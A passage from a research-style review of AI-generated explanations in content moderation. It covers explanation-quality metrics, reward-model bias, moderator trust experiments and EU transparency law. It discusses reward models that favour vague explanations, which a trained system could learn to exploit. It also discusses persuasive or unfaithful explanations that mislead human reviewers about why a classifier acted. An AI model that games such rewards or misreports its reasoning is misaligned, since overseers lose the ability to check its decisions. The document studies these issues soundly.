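An explanation can also be coherent, meaning that the verdict follows from it, without being very helpful. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain a meme before deciding whether it was hateful. Their baseline learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct format and the correct label. Annotators found that the baseline's verdict followed from its explanation in 96 percent of cases, but they rated the explanations only 1.6 out of 4 for helpfulness on average. A score of 1 means that the explanation touches on the content but can't support moderation, and 2 means that a moderator could use it only after major edits.

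One example from the annotation task is a meme that uses a slur in a caption offering transgender people for sale. One model's explanation called the slur hurtful and dehumanising. That is true, and the verdict "hateful" follows from it. But the human reference explanation identified the more specific harm of treating transgender people as objects to be sold.

Mei and colleagues trained their own system, ExPO-HM, on written moderation policies and on identifying the type of attack and its target before training it to give yes-or-no verdicts. Its explanations were all coherent and scored 2.2 for helpfulness. This is an improvement, but the average explanation would still need major edits.

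Mei and colleagues also propose a measure of explanation quality that needs no human rater. It is the entropy of the verdict d once the model has seen the meme x and written the explanation e:

H(d | e, x) = −Σ p(d | e, x) log p(d | e, x)

The entropy is about 0.06 when the model gives one verdict a probability of 99 percent, and 0.69 when it is evenly split between two verdicts. The idea is that a good explanation leads to a clear and correct decision. Across 60 results from different models and training methods, lower entropy went with higher scores from an LLM judge (a correlation of −0.78).

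This correlation compares whole systems, so it doesn't show that low entropy identifies the good explanations within one system. The larger baseline model was slightly more decisive when it was wrong (an average entropy of 0.226) than when it was right (0.278). ExPO-HM was more decisive when it was right (0.019) than when it was wrong (0.048), because its training penalised confident mistakes. A platform would need to check this pattern on its own system before treating a decisive verdict as a sign of a good explanation.

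### Scores that favour vague explanations

Developers also use reward models to give explanations numerical scores, and training then favours outputs with higher scores. In *HARM*, Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) argue that common reward models score good explanations of offensive posts too low because the models' safety training biases them towards inoffensive language.

To test this, they had language models explain each post three times. The first explanation used only the post. For the second, the model also learned whether people considered the post offensive. For the third, it also received people's descriptions of the targeted group and the stereotype. On offensive posts, people and the reward model ArmoRM preferred the most informed explanation this often:

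| Most informed explanation compared with | People | ArmoRM | HARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one based only on the post | 60% | 34% | 87% |
| The one that also used the offensiveness label | 59% | 28% | 81% |

HARM, Vecchi and colleagues' replacement for ArmoRM, reweights the qualities that ArmoRM scores. The human figures are rough because they come from a sample of 200 posts, both offensive and harmless, and many annotations failed quality checks. Still, ArmoRM's scores clearly show the opposite preference. A system trained to maximize ArmoRM's scores would probably learn to leave out the stereotype that makes a post offensive.

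The evidence that inoffensive wording causes this preference is weaker. ArmoRM's scores correlated at up to 0.45 with a separate model's ratings of the explanations as non-offensive. Vecchi and colleagues also rewrote four explanations by hand in milder language, and ArmoRM scored all four higher. One original explained that a joke mocked Ethiopians as starving, while the rewrite mentioned only stereotypes about "nationality and physical appearance". The rewrites are also shorter and vaguer, so something other than the milder language may have raised their scores. The reported average increase of 37 percent matches the average of three of the examples. The fourth rose by more than 1,700 percent from a score close to zero.

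HARM may overcorrect, since it ranks the most informed explanation first much more often than people do. One of the published examples is a racist joke that paracetamol tablets are white "because they work". ArmoRM gave its highest score to an explanation that called the joke harmless, and HARM to one that called it racist but wrongly claimed it implied that people of African descent are white. The explanation that correctly identified the stereotype of Black people as lazy ranked last with ArmoRM and second with HARM. Rewarding explicit language about race therefore does not ensure that the explanation interprets the post correctly.

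### Checking the direction of the interpretation

None of these properties is a reliable substitute for another, but a failure on one can still be informative. An explanation with an invented quotation is ungrounded, and if a verdict contradicts its explanation, at least one of them is wrong. However, an explanation can quote accurately and agree with its verdict and still misinterpret the evidence. Helpfulness ratings come closest to detecting this, because both models and people rated the weakened scam warnings as less helpful. But raters have to recognise the scam to notice that a warning is unhelpful, and the people who most need the warning may not be able to.

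A platform could instead check whether the explanation points in the same direction as the verdict. Two automatic measures from an earlier paper on VEXA by An and colleagues show why this has to be a separate check. One is the share of the detector's evidence words that the explanation repeats. Both explanations of the bank message would get full marks. The other uses a language model to estimate whether the explanation supports a fixed statement:

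correctness = P(supports the statement) + 0.5 × P(neutral)

The statement that the explanation "identifies cues that support assessing message risk" doesn't specify whether the risk is high or low, so an explanation that the cues are routine could also fit it. For a message the detector has flagged, a better statement would be "This message is probably a scam", because the first explanation supports it while one that the cues are routine contradicts it.

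An explanation can also mislead by agreeing with the detector's verdict but overstating its certainty. A score of 0.55 does not establish that a message is a scam, so an explanation that treats the message as a certain scam overstates the result. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026), which adapts fact-checking explanations to different readers, includes a check for this problem. A language model receives the claim, the verdict, the source material and the explanations, and checks whether each explanation preserves the verdict's meaning, scope and important uncertainty. It must quote the exact words that cause a problem. It is also instructed to ignore writing style, which should help keep fluency from affecting the result.

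The model that performs the check could also be misled. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tests judges with ordinary explanations, deliberately persuasive ones, and generic text that looks like an explanation but contains nothing specific to the question. A platform could test its direction check similarly, using weakened, accurate and empty explanations of messages whose correct verdicts it knows.

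A direction check can show that an explanation disagrees with the verdict, but not which of them is wrong. If the bank really did send the message, the second explanation is correct and the detector is wrong. Rewriting the explanation to match the verdict would then remove the only sign of the error, so the platform should send such cases to a person who can see the message, the score and the original explanation. The check would also pass a fluent explanation that defends a mistaken hate speech flag, because the explanation agrees with the verdict, so someone still has to compare the verdict with the post and the policy.

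## Do explanations make trust in moderation better placed?

Calibrated trust means relying on a system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. A moderator who upholds every flag trusts the classifier completely and so catches none of its mistaken flags. An explanation improves calibration only if it widens the gap between how often people accept correct flags and how often they accept wrong ones.

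Suppose that moderators who see only the label uphold 80 percent of right flags and 40 percent of wrong ones, and that a persuasive explanation raises both figures:

| | Label only | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags upheld | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong flags upheld | 40% | 60% |
| Gap | 40 points | 30 points |
| Correct decisions per 100 flags, if 80 flags are right | 64 + 12 = 76 | 72 + 8 = 80 |
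| Correct decisions per 100 flags, if 50 flags are right | 40 + 30 = 70 | 45 + 20 = 65 |

The explanation makes the moderators trust the classifier more, but their trust is less well placed because the gap has shrunk. If most flags are right, overall accuracy still rises, even though the moderators remove 12 harmless posts instead of 8. Persuasion could therefore look like help in an experiment that reports only accuracy.

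### Moderators

Published research with professional moderators is scarce. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) recruited 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat for *Explainability and Hate Speech*. Each judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the policy rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with a structured explanation that highlighted parts of the post and tagged each part's role under the policy. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, "immigrants" is the target and "are parasites" is a dehumanising comparison.

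The moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average. Structured explanations reduced this by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4 percent, while the generic rule made no measurable difference. With structured explanations, 36 percent of the moderators were significantly faster, 52 percent showed no significant change and 12 percent were slower. All the slower ones had started with the structured explanations, so they may still have been getting used to the task. In a survey afterwards, 84 percent preferred structured explanations, and only 8 percent said they consistently took the generic ones into account.

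The planted errors are more relevant to calibration. In each setting, 10 percent of the posts broke no rule. Another 10 percent broke a rule but had a wrong explanation in the settings that showed explanations. Accuracy did not differ significantly between settings, even on these posts. This suggests that experienced moderators can use an explanation without believing it blindly, and they stressed that they still needed to read the post for context. However, the best available model was too inaccurate, so the explanations came from human annotators and the researchers edited in the errors. Moderators might find a fluent paragraph defending a wrong label more convincing than a misplaced tag.

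*Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) made mistakes much more common by using Wikipedia comments on which the model was wrong about half the time, so participants could not do well just by agreeing with it. The 480 crowdworkers, in six groups, predicted what share of people would call each comment toxic, choosing from four ranges. Seeing the model's prediction raised agreement with the model from 43.2 to 53.5 percent but did not improve accuracy. Adding highlighted words to the prediction did not noticeably change agreement or accuracy; accuracy was 52.5 percent without highlights and 52.4 percent with them. As in the Snapchat study, people worked faster (10.0 seconds per comment, down from 11.9) but no more accurately.

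People who saw highlights without a prediction underestimated toxicity more often than people who saw only the comment (35.3 percent of the time, compared with 27.6 percent) and overestimated it less often. The model tended to highlight nothing in comments it considered harmless, so participants may have taken a lack of highlights as a sign that a comment was safe.

Written explanations can help when they are correct. In *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023), 454 crowdworkers judged 30 posts, some with an explanation of the stereotype the post implied or of why it was harmless. On subtly toxic posts, explanations by experts raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and explanations by GPT-3.5 raised it by 2.4. The experts' explanations were always right, while GPT-3.5's were right for only 60 percent of those posts. When GPT-3.5 explained one toxic post as harmless, 39.8 percent of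 participants who saw the explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4 percent of those who saw none. The larger gain from the experts' explanations doesn't show that participants' trust was better placed, because those explanations contained no mistakes for them to reject.

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, deliberately produced explanations for both right and wrong labels. They took 100 tweets from HateXplain, had GPT-3 argue that each was hateful or that it was not, and asked 2,400 people to rate the tweets or the explanations. These are the average hatefulness ratings, from 1 to 5, when every tweet came with an argument that it was hateful, as it would if a classifier had flagged it:

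| Explanation | Harmless tweets | Hateful tweets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 | 0.80 |
| Short argument | 3.64 | 3.94 | 0.30 |
| Step-by-step argument | 3.25 | 4.39 | 1.14 |

The short arguments made harmless tweets seem more hateful and left the ratings of hateful tweets unchanged, so people distinguished the two less well. The step-by-step arguments had the opposite effect. The same model, arguing for the same label, may therefore improve or worsen people's judgement depending on the prompt. The rating gaps are rough estimates, since each average covers about 50 tweets rated three times each, and the study did not test whether the gaps differed significantly.

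Wang and colleagues also estimate that the explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20 percent of tweets. They compared the majority view of three people who saw an explanation with that of three who did not. Two such groups would sometimes disagree even if neither saw an explanation, so the figure probably overstates the harm.

### Arguments for more than one answer

A platform could also show arguments for and against a flag. When Wang and colleagues put both next to each tweet, average ratings stayed close to those given without any explanation. The arguments no longer misled people much, but did not clearly help them.

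Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, found a larger benefit among people reporting illegal posts. Their 450 participants in Germany chose which law a post broke. One group worked unaided, another saw a single suggested law with a short rationale, and the third saw arguments for and against several laws, with none preselected. Each assisted participant received one correct and one wrong piece of advice.

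| Share choosing the right law | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| When the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

The difference is large and statistically significant only when the AI was wrong. Wrong suggestions did the most damage when they were close to the right answer, as when the AI suggested the law on incitement to crime instead of the law on hate speech. This is a concern for moderation, where plausible mistakes are also the hardest to notice.

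Taken at face value, these figures imply that a single suggestion would produce more correct reports overall if the AI were right more than about 86 percent of the time. As in the invented example, a system can improve the total while making its remaining errors harder to catch. The arguments also slowed decisions. When the advice was correct, the median decision took 236 seconds with the arguments and 204 with the single suggestion.

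The study can't show that the arguments themselves caused the improvement. The interface gave stronger arguments for the wrong law and often only weak or placeholder text for the others, so participants may have done better mainly because no answer was preselected. No group saw the suggested law without a rationale, so the harm from wrong advice could have come from the suggestion, the rationale or both. The arguments also didn't help participants write better reasons for their own reports.

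Experiments outside moderation give mixed results. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people who could not check an AI's answers. The AI's written reasoning and post-hoc explanations made them more likely to accept its answers, whether right or wrong, and only dual explanations helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that explanations helped people check factual claims overall, but people given a wrong explanation were less accurate than people given no help.

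The best evidence that explanations do make trust better placed comes from questions in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), language-model explanations raised the share of correct predictions that people agreed with from 62.5 to 89.2 percent, and the share of wrong predictions they corrected from 27.5 to 47.5 percent. Even with explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong predictions.

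Explanations may have helped with LSAT questions because the questions contain the information needed to check an argument. Moderators can check only part of an explanation. They can compare a quotation with the post and the rule, but they can't check whether the quoted words caused the flag. People may also feel that they understand a model when they don't. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent.

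### Affected users

For a user whose post was removed, calibrated trust would mean accepting a correct decision and appealing a mistaken one. Researchers have mostly measured other outcomes, such as whether users break the rules again or consider the removal fair.

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*. They found that explaining removals was associated with lower odds of further removals, and that explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. The association suggests, but does not establish, that explanations teach people the rules. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a forum thread that quotes the study's abstract, one participant took the study to mean that every removal should come with a reason the user can act on.

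That may be good advice, but the study is observational. Communities that explain their removals may also have clearer rules or more patient moderators, and moderators may be more willing to explain a removal to someone who seems to have made an honest mistake. Statistical models can adjust only for recorded differences. Even if explanations did reduce later removals, users' trust would not necessarily be better placed, because someone who lost a legitimate post might avoid the subject in future.

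Perceived fairness has the same limitation, because an explanation that persuaded people to accept mistaken removals would also raise it. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed Reddit users and found that those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (Cai, Patel and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations in an online experiment, which is a better way to identify their effects than a survey, but it also measured perceptions of fairness and justice.

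*Who, Why, and How* provides more recent data on automated moderators, covering 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Users complied most, and reduced their posting least, after messages from bots. Posting fell most after messages from shared "modteam" accounts. These results challenge the assumption that people respond better to a human moderator, but this study is also observational, and communities choose which cases to leave to bots. The study identified bots by words such as "auto" in their usernames, so many were probably simple scripts rather than language models that write their own reasons.

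"Compliance" in that study means that a user neither sharply reduced their posting nor had an unusually high rate of further removals. The measure does not account for whether the original removal was correct. A user who gave up a permitted topic but kept posting about other things would count as compliant.

Distrust can also be reasonable. Experts interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* widely agreed that a lack of transparency erodes trust, and a user who receives only a reference to the Community Guidelines has little reason to trust the decision. To test whether better notices make trust better placed, a platform could randomly assign users to different notices and have independent reviewers check a sample of the removals, including those nobody appealed. Good notices would increase appeals against mistaken removals more than appeals against correct ones.

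### Raters of generated explanations

In other studies, people rate explanations without making a moderation decision. For *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) surveyed 15 AI researchers before and after showing them four language models' explanations of abusive language. The participants' average ratings of such explanations fell by 47.78 percent for usefulness and 64.32 percent for trustworthiness.

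This finding is about the models of that time. The study used open models that are far behind current systems, namely the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and the base versions of FLAN-Alpaca, FLAN-T5 and mT0. It also prompted and trained them in several ways, some of which worked much better than others. By comparison, people rated GPT-5.2's scam warnings for VEXA around 4 out of 5 when the warnings were not deliberately weakened.

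The fall in trust may have been justified, since the most common complaint was logical errors. But the survey covered explanations in general and did not measure whether the researchers trusted good ones more than bad ones. Even the reference explanations, which the team built from human annotations, did not satisfy the participants 38.55 percent of the time.

Eleven of the 15 participants wanted explanations to match human reasoning, and only three wanted them to match the model's. One wanted an explanation to "guide my own reasoning". The preference is understandable in someone trying to work out what a post means, but it would lead them to choose explanation A over explanation B in the invented hate speech case. If AI researchers have this preference, a platform should not expect its users to rate explanations higher for being faithful.

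The LUT University master's thesis *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (Aziz, 2026) examined whether people can tell faithful explanations from merely plausible ones. Eight participants rated 100 hate speech decisions under four conditions: a label from the classifier BERT, an explanation by a GPT model, a GPT explanation based on BERT's label, and a GPT explanation based on both BERT's label and SHAP weights. They rated the GPT explanations above the label alone for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness. When the label was wrong, their trust was still 96 to 98 percent as high as when it was right.

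That looks like badly calibrated trust. The 9,600 ratings describe these eight people in detail, but eight people are too few to establish how common such trust is among moderators. If none of eight randomly chosen people could recognise a faithful explanation, the share of the population who could might still be as high as 31 percent, the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval.

The thesis's other main result, that participants' ratings of faithfulness had almost no correlation with "ground-truth faithfulness", has a more basic problem. Aziz based the ground truth on the words that HateXplain's annotators had highlighted, which show what people considered hateful rather than what BERT used. The result therefore shows that the ratings did not track agreement with the annotators, but leaves open whether participants could recognise a faithful explanation.

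### What the studies varied

Few of these experiments varied faithfulness, groundedness or readability by itself:

| Study | What differed | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Calabrese and colleagues | A general rule or tags on the post, with some errors | Readability and groundedness |
| Carton and colleagues | The amount and source of the highlights | Faithfulness, in one comparison |
| Zhang and colleagues | Explanations by experts or by GPT-3.5 | Groundedness |
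| Wang and colleagues | Which label the explanation defended | None |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | One suggestion or several sets of arguments | None |
| Aziz | Whether GPT received BERT's label and SHAP weights | Faithfulness, mixed with other changes |

The studies of affected users mainly test whether an explanation is given or how it is worded, and Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared participants' opinions before and after they saw explanations. None of these studies isolates the effect of faithfulness.

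Carton and colleagues came closest to testing whether faithfulness matters, though almost by accident. One group of participants saw toxic keywords chosen by a separate, simpler classifier, so the highlights did not necessarily match the reasons for the displayed prediction. Participants were correct 51.8 percent of the time with these keywords and 52.4 percent with the main model's own highlights, and the difference was far too small to be significant. Faithfulness may not have affected their accuracy, but the keyword version also highlighted fewer words, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 5 percentage points or more.

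### An experiment on faithfulness

To test whether faithful explanations help people catch wrong flags, an experiment would have to vary faithfulness while keeping plausibility the same. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varies two related factors separately, the correctness of a model's reasoning and its tone. But correct reasoning may still be unfaithful, so a test of faithfulness would need a different design.

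Two groups of moderators who see identical posts, labels and explanations should respond alike on average, even if the explanations accurately describe only one group's classifier. So faithfulness can help moderators only if they learn something from earlier explanations that they can use on later flags.

Researchers could therefore train two hate speech classifiers with different faults. One would overreact to words for nationalities, and the other to phrases such as "go back", even in "I can't wait to go back next summer". In a learning phase, moderators would see hateful posts that contain both elements and that both classifiers flag. Half of the moderators assigned to each classifier would see explanations that name the nationality, and the other half explanations that name the phrase:

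| | Explanation names the nationality | Explanation names the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier, which overreacts to nationalities | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| Second classifier, which overreacts to the phrase | Unfaithful | Faithful |

The explanations in both columns would be identical, so they would be equally plausible, well grounded and readable, and would differ only in how truthfully they described the classifier. Moderators would then judge new flags from their assigned classifier without explanations, and the researchers would record how many right and wrong flags the moderators upheld. Another group would see only labels throughout, to show whether either kind of explanation is better than none.

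Participants should include professional moderators working at their normal speed, and the wrong flags should be hard enough that people miss some when they read only the post. The researchers should also vary how often the classifier is wrong, because people may check less carefully when mistakes are rare.

A platform would have good reason to require faithful explanations in its review queue if they helped moderators catch more wrong flags while upholding as many right ones. If moderators did no better with them, they might need only a grounded explanation that helps them check the post quickly.

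## What the law requires a moderation explanation to contain

Platforms in the EU have to explain their moderation decisions. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, mostly requires these explanations to be grounded and readable. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires faithful explanations, but only for certain automated decisions.

### Article 17 of the Digital Services Act

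Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting providers to send users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict a user's content, payments or account because the content is illegal or breaks their terms. Hosting providers are services that store what their users post, so the duty doesn't cover a school that labels an essay AI-written.

The duty also excludes "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which presumably covers a lot of spam and many scams. If a scam detector flags an honest business's posts by mistake, the business is still entitled to a statement, because its posts aren't deceptive. But the platform probably won't send one if it accepts the detector's result.

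| What the statement must contain | Closest criterion |
|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | Groundedness in the record |
| The facts and circumstances relied on | Groundedness in the content and the record, and possibly faithfulness |
| The use made of automated means | Groundedness in the record |
| The legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it | Groundedness in the content and the policy |
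| Clear and user-friendly information on redress | Readability |

Article 17 also requires the information to be easy to understand and "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", so that the user can appeal effectively.

The words "relied on" could be read as requiring faithfulness. If the classifier removed the invented hate speech post by itself, mostly because of the word for the nationality, then that word is arguably a fact the platform relied on, and explanation A leaves it out. However, the only example Article 17 gives of such facts is whether the decision followed someone's notice or the platform's own investigation, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of the procedure rather than how a classifier reaches its output.

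Platforms must disclose their use of automation, but they don't have to explain how the classifier decided. Article 17 covers "the use made of automated means", including whether they detected the content. This could be read to require more than a yes or no, but the EU's public database of these statements has only two fields for it. According to *Automated Transparency* (2024), one field records whether software detected the content and the other whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. TikTok's statements include the sentence "We have used automated measures in making this decision", but don't describe what the measures responded to.

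Two other articles of the DSA cover the moderation system as a whole. Platforms must explain in their terms and conditions how they use algorithmic decision-making and publish yearly reports with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Neither article entitles a user to learn why the software flagged a particular post.

### What platforms actually write

Online platforms must send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission's DSA Transparency Database. The database listed more than 4.7 billion statements in November 2026, according to *Record Sufficiency*.

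Many of these statements contain almost no information about the content. *Automated Transparency* reports that Google Shopping entered the same template in the mandatory field for facts and circumstances in 99.5 percent of its statements. In 98.5 percent of its statements, TikTok wrote only that the decision followed its own investigations. Facebook and Instagram used only two entries, one for accounts and one for content. The entry for content was "This content was determined to violate terms of use". AliExpress was an exception and explained, for example, that a seller had selected the wrong brand name for a product.

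Later studies found the same pattern. Esser and Spanakis (2025), in *Linking Transparency and Accountability*, collected about 1.2 billion statements from TikTok and found that ten explanations accounted for over 85 percent of them. *Record Sufficiency* examined 25 statements from 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, and under a stricter reading, 24 lacked such an explanation. The remaining statement, about the removal of a browser extension, named two permissions that the extension requested but didn't use. The sample is tiny, and a language model coded it before the author checked the results. But the browser extension statement shows that a specific reason can fit in a short entry.

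*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an audit of 353 million statements from eight social networks, left out the free-text fields because a sample suggested they would not help answer its research questions. The fields on automation may be wrong. Esser and Spanakis cite the audit's finding that X reported no automation to the database, although it disclosed automation in its own transparency reports. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) also found inconsistencies in how platforms report their decisions.

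The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a German civil rights organisation, argues that statements like TikTok's break the law. GFF's *Complaint against TikTok Technology Limited*, addressed to the Irish regulator, quotes an explanation of a hate speech decision that describes the rule in general terms and never mentions the post. According to the German legal commentaries GFF relies on, a platform must name the exact provision and say which aspect of the content is at issue. That reading fits the words "clear and specific" well, but it comes from one side of a dispute and is not a ruling.

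A vague database entry also doesn't prove that the user received a vague notice. For example, platforms must include information on redress in the notice, but the database has no field for it. This could explain why 98 percent of annotations in the study by Esser and Spanakis recorded no clear information on redress in TikTok's statements.

### Language models and the missing rule

If a statement doesn't name the rule, a language model could try to find it. Esser and Spanakis divided TikTok's policies into 124 passages and had legal research assistants choose the best match for each of 100 statements. They then tested how often different methods ranked that passage first:

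| Method | Share ranked first |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 40% |
| OpenAI embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) | 56% |
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 58% |
| BM25 and embeddings combined | 71% |

The combined method adds the two scores with a weight α:

S = α × keyword score + (1 − α) × embedding score

An α of 0.2 gave the best result, but Esser and Spanakis compared several values on the same 100 statements, so the result may be somewhat lower on new ones. The assistants often disagreed with one another (kappa averaged 0.243), partly because several passages could plausibly match a vague statement. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore have been reasonable answers.

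Even a perfect match would only show which rule fits TikTok's stock explanation. The model has no access to the post or the decision, so its output can't establish that the post broke that rule or that TikTok applied it. If a platform used such a tool to complete its own statements, the statements would look more specific but contain no new information about the case.

*Towards More Granular Reasoning* suggests that the database's design partly causes vague reporting. Platforms must choose one of 17 categories, and the catch-all for other violations of their terms has subcategories, such as nudity and age restrictions, that overlap with more specific categories. This overlap is visible in the list itself, so that part of the argument is sound. GPT-4.1 also used the catch-all most often when it sorted passages from 31 services' policies into the 17 categories, but this is weak evidence because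 a human annotator agreed with only about 30 percent of its choices among the specific categories. The overlap also doesn't explain why platforms put templates in free-text fields.

*Automated Transparency* reports that over 99.8 percent of statements are based on a platform's terms instead of the law. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* presents this figure as the share of statements that use the catch-all category, but a statement based on the terms can still name a specific category, such as hate speech.

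### The GDPR and the procedure "actually applied"

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found she wasn't creditworthy. When she sought an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information, including a score, that indicated very good credit.

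The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. This clearly requires faithfulness, because Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how the real assessment reached its result and could not describe a different calculation instead.

Under the judgment, the explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell someone how much a change in their data would have changed the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the aim as letting people understand which of their data the system used and how.

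If the removal was automatic, Explanation A would fail this test because the classifier didn't apply the rule against calls for exclusion. Explanation C, the list of forty weights, would probably fail because it is too hard to follow. Explanation B comes closest to passing, especially if it includes the result of the erasure test, which is the kind of statement the Court suggested: "Without the word for the nationality, your post would have scored 0.22 and stayed up."

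The person may still be unable to check whether the explanation is true. The Austrian court had asked whether the information must let her verify that the decision was really based on it. An expert had proposed disclosing the formula, the value assigned to each of her characteristics, and a list of other scores for comparison. The Court required an explanation of the real procedure but did not include a right to verify it. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

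Whether the right covers moderation depends on the decision. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* quotes the two-part test in Article 22(1) in a commentary on an earlier credit-scoring case. The decision must be "based solely on automated processing" and must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An automatic ban on an account that someone earns a living from could well meet both conditions, but the automatic removal of one joke probably wouldn't be significant enough.

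The rule usually doesn't cover a decision that a human reviews, but it may still apply if the moderator approves whatever the classifier flags. In the earlier case, the Court held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score. The same reasoning might apply to a hate score, although a moderator who reads the post has more information than a lender who sees only a number.

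### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. According to *Record Sufficiency*, an explanation under Article 86 must describe the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. It must therefore accurately describe what the system contributed, but not necessarily how it computed its output.

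Article 86 of the EU AI Act generally doesn't apply to content moderation. It covers uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and moderation by online platforms isn't on the list. The list does include systems that detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests, so Article 86 might cover a detector of AI-written text if a school used it in an exam. This is less clear for an essay written at home.

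"EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (for the uses in Annex III) and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so lawyers could dispute its formal starting date. But the article depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

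### A lawful explanation that misreports the classifier

Suppose the platform removes the invented post automatically and sends explanation A. The notice names the rule, quotes the words that break it, states that software detected and removed the post, and links to an appeal form. This makes it far more specific than most of the statements in the database. The notice satisfies Article 17 unless a regulator reads "relied on" literally, but it gives the user the wrong idea of why the software acted.

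A regulator would be unlikely to notice that explanation A is unfaithful, because discovering this would require the classifier's scores with and without the nationality. *Record Sufficiency* found a similar problem when it tested automatic checks on an invented decision record in which a dissenting vote had been changed to agreement. The false record passed every check, and only a comparison with a separate log would have exposed it.

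This is arguably a defect in the law, because users can't contest a cause they don't know about. The Court of Justice said in the credit case that people need to understand the reasons that led to a decision before they can challenge it. Courts also hold public bodies to their original reasons. *Record Sufficiency* cites a 2020 judgment in which the US Supreme Court limited review to the grounds an agency invoked when it acted, and treated later reasons as suspect. Platforms aren't public agencies, but an explanation that a second model writes after the classifier has decided is suspect for the same reason. Biased enforcement is another risk, since a platform could give a valid reason for every removal while its classifier mainly catches posts about one nationality.

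One argument against requiring platforms to state a classifier's real reasons is that those reasons don't decide an appeal. Under Article 20 of the DSA, a platform must reverse a removal if the complaint shows that the post is neither illegal nor against its terms. A user who proved that the nationality drove the score would still lose if the quoted phrase broke the rule. Article 20 also forbids platforms to decide complaints solely by automated means, so a qualified person should be able to catch a wrong label whatever caused it. Such a duty would also be hard to enforce while researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness, and platforms might respond with more fluent accounts of their classifiers that nobody has tested.

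For a single removal, the argument against is stronger, because a justification that the user can check is more useful in an appeal than an attribution. But that argument doesn't answer the concern about biased enforcement. Article 20 requires platforms to handle complaints without discrimination, but a user is unlikely to allege discrimination when the notice omits the only sign of it, and users whose violating posts the classifier misses don't appeal. The yearly accuracy reports are a better place to address this, but Article 15 doesn't explicitly require separate figures for the groups that posts mention, and an overall error rate can look good even if the classifier treats one nationality very differently.
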